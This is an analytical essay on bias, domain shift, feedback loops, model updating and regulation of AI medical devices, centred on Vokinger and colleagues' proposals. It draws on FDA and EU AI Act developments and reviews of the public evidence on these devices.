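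None of these experiments tests the commentary's proposal that developers use explanations to debug a model before release. Developers have more time and can compare thousands of cases, so they may well notice that a pneumonia model relies on bones. But a table of false alarms by age would reveal the same fault without a heatmap. Explanations are more useful once such a table has shown a gap and the developer wants to know its cause.

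### Domain shift and what to monitor

A system that passes its tests can still go wrong when it meets different patients. The commentary calls this domain shift and gives the example of a system developed on US data and used in another country. Consider a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it also clears 90% of people without the disease. Among 1,000 patients:

| Patients with the disease | True positives | False positives | Share of positive results that are correct |
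|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but in the second about two-thirds of the positive results are false. A doctor who trusts a positive result there as much as in the first setting will order many unnecessary biopsies.

Other shifts can make the system itself less accurate. In *Continual learning in medical image analysis*, Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) list differences in patients, scanner manufacturer, tissue staining, imaging protocol and slice thickness. Medical definitions also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016 in terms of organ dysfunction. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

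Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim want monitoring after authorization to cover three things:

- **Sociodemographic characteristics.** Are the patients in the clinic like those in the training data?
- **Risk factors.** Do they have the same overall level of risk?
- **Performance.** How accurate are the predictions overall and in each subgroup?

A hospital can check the first two as soon as patients arrive, because it needs only their records. These checks would detect a change like the one in the table if the patients' risk factors also differed, but they would miss a new scanner or a new definition of sepsis.

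Performance is the most informative of the three and the hardest to measure, because the hospital has to know which patients had the disease. If a dermatology clinic biopsies only the lesions its software flags, the melanomas the software misses aren't counted, and sensitivity looks too high. Subgroup results also accumulate slowly. A clinic that sees one melanoma a month on dark skin needs 20 months to collect 20 cases, so hospitals would probably have to pool their data.

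Law (2025), in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, reported that four years after the commentary, the FDA was still seeking comments on practical ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in device performance. Developers had evaluated many of the AI devices on the US market mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA noted are not designed to predict how a device will perform in use.

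### Feedback loops

A system can also cause domain shift itself, by changing what doctors do and therefore the data. The commentary defines these feedback loops in one sentence and gives no example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical one involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and risky, the hospital in the example does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

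1. A model trained on records from 2015–20 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival.
2. The hospital applies its rule and does not offer ECMO.
3. The patient dies, and the death enters the records as a correct prediction.
4. The developer retrains the model on the new records, in which no transplant patient received ECMO. It now predicts 0% survival for such patients.

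Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't find out from its own data, so the loop has turned a doubtful estimate for one subgroup into a fixed bias against it.

A feedback loop can also make a useful model look bad. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure for each of 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors respond with early treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients develop dangerously low blood pressure, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If the developer retrains it on these results, it will predict 20% for similar patients. Doctors who give early treatment only when the predicted risk is above 30% will then stop treating these patients early, and 40 of the next 100 will develop dangerously low blood pressure.

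Vokinger and colleagues say that monitoring would help to identify feedback loops, but their third measure, performance, could mislead in both examples. The ECMO model looks accurate because the hospital acts on its predictions, and the sepsis model looks inaccurate because treatment works. To detect these effects, a hospital also has to record who received a prediction and what the doctors did next. Alternatively, it could compare wards randomly assigned to use the model or not. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but warn that they are slow and expensive.

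Vaid and colleagues estimated how large these effects could be in a 2023 simulation with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after it was used and retrained once. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% if a kidney injury model was already in use. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

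The loss of specificity means more false alarms. The ranges are wide and the researchers simulated the effects on care, so these numbers are a warning about what could happen, not an estimate of what hospitals are experiencing. They also describe patients as a whole, so they don't show whether some groups fared worse. Vaid, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, advises health systems to track the people whom predictions affect.

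### Updating a model

When a system's performance deteriorates, Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim propose updating it with data collected after authorization. They also suggest that continual learning, in which a model learns from new data while retaining what it learned before, might reduce systematic errors. Two months earlier, they had published a separate comment on the subject, *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (2021), in Lancet Digital Health.

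Updating a model is a sensible response to many kinds of domain shift. If a hospital buys a new scanner, labelled images from it can teach the model what disease looks like on that scanner. *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice* (Lee and Lee, 2020), which the commentary cites, describes the main technical danger, catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes the parameters that hold the earlier learning, so accuracy on the old task can drop suddenly.

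Forgetting can bring back a bias that the developer had reduced. In the one-parameter example, equal weights for groups A and B moved θ to 0.40. If the developer then updates the model on ordinary new patients, 90% of them from group A, θ drifts back towards 0.24 and group B loses what it had gained. An image model could get worse at recognizing melanoma on dark skin after months of updates on data from a clinic with mostly light-skinned patients.

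Retraining on the old and new data together avoids most forgetting, but it takes a lot of computing, and Lee and Lee point out that limits on patients' consent can make the old records unavailable. Kumari and colleagues describe several alternatives. Rehearsal methods mix stored or artificial examples of the old data into the new. Regularization methods limit changes to what the model has already learned, and architectural methods alter the model's structure, for example by adding new parts for new tasks.

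These methods address forgetting, but they don't correct new data that a feedback loop has distorted. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data can remove useful signals from it, as in the sepsis example. In all three of Vaid's scenarios, the newly trained models did worse than the original. Developers should therefore test each update against the old version, by subgroup, on data that the system has not influenced. Vaid and colleagues also recommend simulating the update strategy at each hospital beforehand.

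Lee and Lee suggest starting where a changing model can do little harm. A model could predict deaths within three months without doctors seeing its predictions, then learn from the actual outcomes. This also avoids the feedback loop, since the predictions can't affect care. They want a randomized trial before anyone uses such a model to change treatment.

In 2020, Lee and Lee wrote that the few automated systems they knew the FDA had approved were "locked", meaning that they could not learn after approval. Updates remained rare as the number of devices grew. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices were reported to have been updated with new data.

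## Vokinger's case for evidence and transparency requirements

Vokinger and colleagues ask fairly little of regulators in their 2021 commentary. Besides the subgroup results and checklists that developers would give the FDA, they want monitoring after authorization, but don't say whether the developer, the hospital or the agency should do it. They say their strategies "should become best practice", but propose no new law, no minimum performance for any group and no penalty for withholding the figures.

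Vokinger asks for much more in her other work, including clinical trials for riskier devices, authorizations that might expire, and public information about every device. She bases these proposals partly on two studies of devices already on the market.

### How AI devices reached the market

Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, counted the machine learning devices that reached the US and European markets between January 2015 and March 2020. They found 222 in the United States and 240 in Europe, including 124 in both. In the United States, 204 devices (92%) had 510(k) clearance, which requires only substantial equivalence to an earlier device. Fifteen came through the De Novo route and three through premarket approval. The 510(k) share has since risen to about 96%, and by September 2026 the FDA's list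 had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Counting the devices was difficult, especially in Europe, which had no complete public register of CE-marked devices. The researchers searched national databases, news articles and manufacturers' websites, and 90 of their 240 European devices came from outside the official databases. The true number may be higher. The FDA publishes summaries, but Muehlematter and colleagues call the information in them "vague and scarce". For example, their search of FDA records missed SnoreSounds, which the agency's document describes as software to help evaluate snoring. They learned from a news item that it used neural networks.

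Of the 124 devices sold in both places, 80 reached Europe first. Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that Europe's checks may be less rigorous, though they say this needs more analysis. Companies may also have applied there first. More worryingly, 85 of the 240 European devices in their study were in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance.

In the second study, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through their predicates, the earlier devices that manufacturers had cited to justify 510(k) clearance. More than a third descended from a device without AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed often along the chain of predicates.

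*Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), a book chapter by Vokinger and colleagues, gives the example of Arterys Oncology DL, which the FDA cleared in 2018 to help doctors diagnose liver and lung cancer. Its chain of predicates goes back to heart imaging software from 1998, which the FDA had cleared as equivalent to devices sold before 1976. The FDA's 2018 decision contains no information about clinical validation.

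The FDA can't learn much about bias by comparing a new system with software that never learned from patient data, because that software can't serve as a benchmark for whether the new system learned from the right patients. But manufacturers can include performance data in a 510(k) application, so a new device may have been tested even if its predicate is old. The 2023 study also found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components.

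### The 2022 lifecycle proposals

The chapter develops ideas from a 2019 JAMA article by Hwang, Kesselheim and Vokinger. It mainly argues that regulators should follow a device throughout its life, since software can keep changing after authorization.

Vokinger argues in the chapter that, ideally, devices that predict, diagnose or treat should go through prospective trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients before they enter the market. Such trials enrol patients and follow them over time. The amount of testing should depend on the risk, so a program that removes noise from scans could face a lighter test than one that diagnoses cancer, but Vokinger doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk requires.

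"Safe harbors" are types of change that manufacturers and regulators agree on beforehand and that wouldn't necessarily need a new review. A manufacturer could improve a device's performance under a safe harbor if the device's intended use and type of input stayed the same and the manufacturer agreed that the change posed no safety risk. A change from "aid in diagnosis" to "definitive diagnosis" could fall outside the safe harbor and need a new review.

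A safe harbor for better performance could allow updates that introduce new bias. Suppose one group has 90% of all cancer cases, and a system detects 90% of the cancers in that group and 80% in everyone else, for an overall sensitivity of 89%. After an update, it detects 93% in the larger group and 65% in the smaller one. Overall sensitivity rises to 90.2%, so the update counts as an improvement, although the system now misses 35% of cancers in the smaller group instead of 20%. To prevent this, the agreed terms would have to include limits for each subgroup, and the chapter doesn't mention any.

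Small changes can also add up to a large one. The chapter therefore suggests regular audits against outcomes chosen at authorization, or having authorizations expire automatically after a period such as five years. Expiry would make the regulator review the accumulated changes and how the device had performed in use. But if all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list had to be renewed every five years, the agency would have about 320 renewals a year, nearly twice the 168 machine learning devices it authorized in 2024.

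Manufacturers would bear costs too. In the 2021 survey, small companies marketed 77% of the US devices. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that lifecycle regulation is already creating barriers to entry and concentrating the market. Matching requirements to risk would reduce this problem, and it would make sense to limit expiry to devices that have changed or could do serious harm.

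The last group of proposals concerns public information. The FDA's summaries should state whether a device contains AI and whether its algorithm is locked or keeps learning. The chapter cites Illumeo, an image management system that its manufacturer promoted as "adaptive", although the FDA's summary doesn't use that word. It also proposes that manufacturers tell the public about changes to their algorithms and updated performance, and that European authorities publish summaries as the FDA does.

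This list does not include performance by subgroup. The 2021 commentary asks for it to be disclosed during authorization, but the public may never see that disclosure. A doctor treating a dark-skinned patient would need the subgroup figures in a public summary, which would require combining the two proposals.

### Testing AI like a trainee doctor

In 2025, Vokinger proposed in NEJM AI that medical AI should be assessed the way trainee clinicians are. Trainees pass examinations, work under supervision and gain independence gradually, and nobody tests them on every case they might meet.

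In August 2026 the FDA raised a similar idea for generative AI, which produces text or images and can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach", inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. A device would first go through benchmark tests outside the clinic, and the manufacturer would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions.

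Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for the benchmark tests. One is subgroup performance, which covers demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels. The clinical stage has five options, ranging from tests on past patients' data, through a trial run in which doctors don't see the outputs, to a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. The chapter also allows for this, since it matches testing to risk.

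There is more tension over timing. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, strongly favours this trade because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would predict. Vokinger's chapter also calls for better monitoring, but it starts from the premise that evidence at market entry is too limited. The trade would be hardest on small groups of patients, because monitoring takes longest to reveal errors in these groups and they would be exposed to undetected faults for longer than anyone else.

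The resemblance to Vokinger's proposal doesn't show that she influenced the FDA. Innolitics names three works that the agency cites for the comparison with clinicians, all by other researchers. The discussion paper isn't policy; the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for early input, with comments due by October 19, 2026.

### What the public can see

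Reviews since 2021 have found that public summaries still contain little about patient groups. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized up to July 2023, 95.5% had summaries with no demographic information about the patients studied. Only 60 summaries (8.7%) reported an assessment of bias, meaning separate results for at least one kind of subgroup. Of these, 49 reported results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, and 1 by skin tone.

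Reporting of bias assessments rose from 2.5% of devices authorized before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. The FDA's Action Plan and the commentary both date from 2021, but the comparison can't show whether either contributed to the increase, and some of the later devices were authorized before the commentary came out.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Their summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the devices. They included information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of these studies and on age subgroups for 23.2%, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. Only 12 of the studies were randomized, and the summaries didn't give the design for 259.

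Evidence that devices improve patients' health is even scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials. In 28 of these trials the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and only three measured an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine reported any subgroup analysis, and three of those covered race or ethnicity.

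The title overstates what the researchers could establish. They identified registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial without a link. None of the 34 trials they found took place solely in one country other than the United States, but their reference list includes MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that used an FDA-cleared product. The true number is probably somewhat higher than the three they found, though it would have to be many times higher to change the overall picture.

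Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a stricter system than Vokinger's. It would require tests on diverse past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then an outcome trial of at least 2,000. Even 2,000 patients may be too few to check for bias. If 10% belong to a minority group and half of all patients get the AI, each arm has about 100 patients from that group. If the AI cut their death rate from 10% to 5%, the trial would probably fail to detect the difference.

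Recalls don't make up for the missing evidence, because a system that misses more cancers on dark skin could stay on the market for years without being recalled. Windecker and colleagues found that 30% of recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. Hardware may explain some of this difference, since two-thirds of the recalled devices included it, against about a quarter of the rest, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. Among the 691 devices, the reasons for recall included flipped images, wrong doses and low battery life.

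### What may be in the FDA's files

All these reviews rely on public records, but manufacturers send the FDA more than it publishes, so an application may have included subgroup results that its public summary omits. Windecker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Abulibdeh and colleagues add that missing public evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA also does monitoring that the public can't see.

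This objection is serious for anyone using the reviews to judge the commentary's advice, because they can't tell from public summaries whether developers submit subgroup results to the FDA. The FDA could clear this up without revealing trade secrets by publishing the number of applications that contain subgroup results.

Still, the objection doesn't apply to the 218 of 903 devices whose summaries explicitly report that there was no clinical performance study, though some of these devices, such as software that sorts work lists, may not need one. Companies are also unlikely to be keeping many successful outcome trials secret, because such trials are expensive and a company that could show its product saved lives would want hospitals to know. But a company may well prefer to keep unflattering subgroup results private.

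Even complete FDA files wouldn't help a hospital choose between two products if the files weren't public. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that without public data, clinicians and patients can't judge for themselves whether a device improves care. Vokinger and colleagues also wanted doctors to be able to tell whether a system suits their patients. So the reviews are strong evidence of a lack of transparency but weaker evidence of a lack of testing.

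### The rules in late 2026

The FDA now has something close to the chapter's safe harbors. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, 2024). The chapter's safe harbors would be a list of allowable changes for the whole industry, whereas the FDA reviews each plan separately, so its reviewers can ask for subgroup limits.

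The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 is closer to the commentary's proposals. It recommends that manufacturers describe the patients in their training and test data, report performance by subgroup and plan how to monitor the device in use. But FDA guidance, draft or final, doesn't bind manufacturers.

There is no good reason to credit Vokinger's work with these changes. The FDA published its first discussion paper on regulating changes to machine learning software in April 2019, months before the JAMA article, and according to Covington, change control plans appeared as early as 2020.

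The European Union has gone further by putting requirements into law. Its AI Act applies to many industries and treats AI medical devices as high-risk if a notified body has to assess them. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Developers must look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, which could prompt a developer to ask whether health costs measure the need for care.

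Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they reach the market. It requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Few medical devices currently learn this way. Article 10 may matter more for a locked model that its developer periodically retrains, as in the ECMO example, because it requires developers to pay special attention to bias where outputs influence future inputs.

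In Swissinfo's *AI regulations must strike a balance between innovation and safety*, Vokinger says that Switzerland doesn't currently need rules as comprehensive as the EU's. She would rather have each sector identify its own risks and gaps, to avoid over-regulation. She contrasts the EU's general rules with the FDA's work on rules for medical devices, and praises the agency for developing its policies openly.

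In the same interview, she warns that companies have tested many AI devices in only one country, often a large one such as China or the United States, and that the results may not hold for Swiss patients. Switzerland might therefore need to set its own requirements before authorizing them. This would be expensive for a small market, and Vokinger accepts that Switzerland can't isolate itself in medicine. Article 10 of the EU's general law already requires data to take account of the geographical setting where a system will be used, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary.

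Medical device makers don't have to comply with these articles yet. The original deadline was August 2027, and the EU has reportedly postponed it to August 2028.
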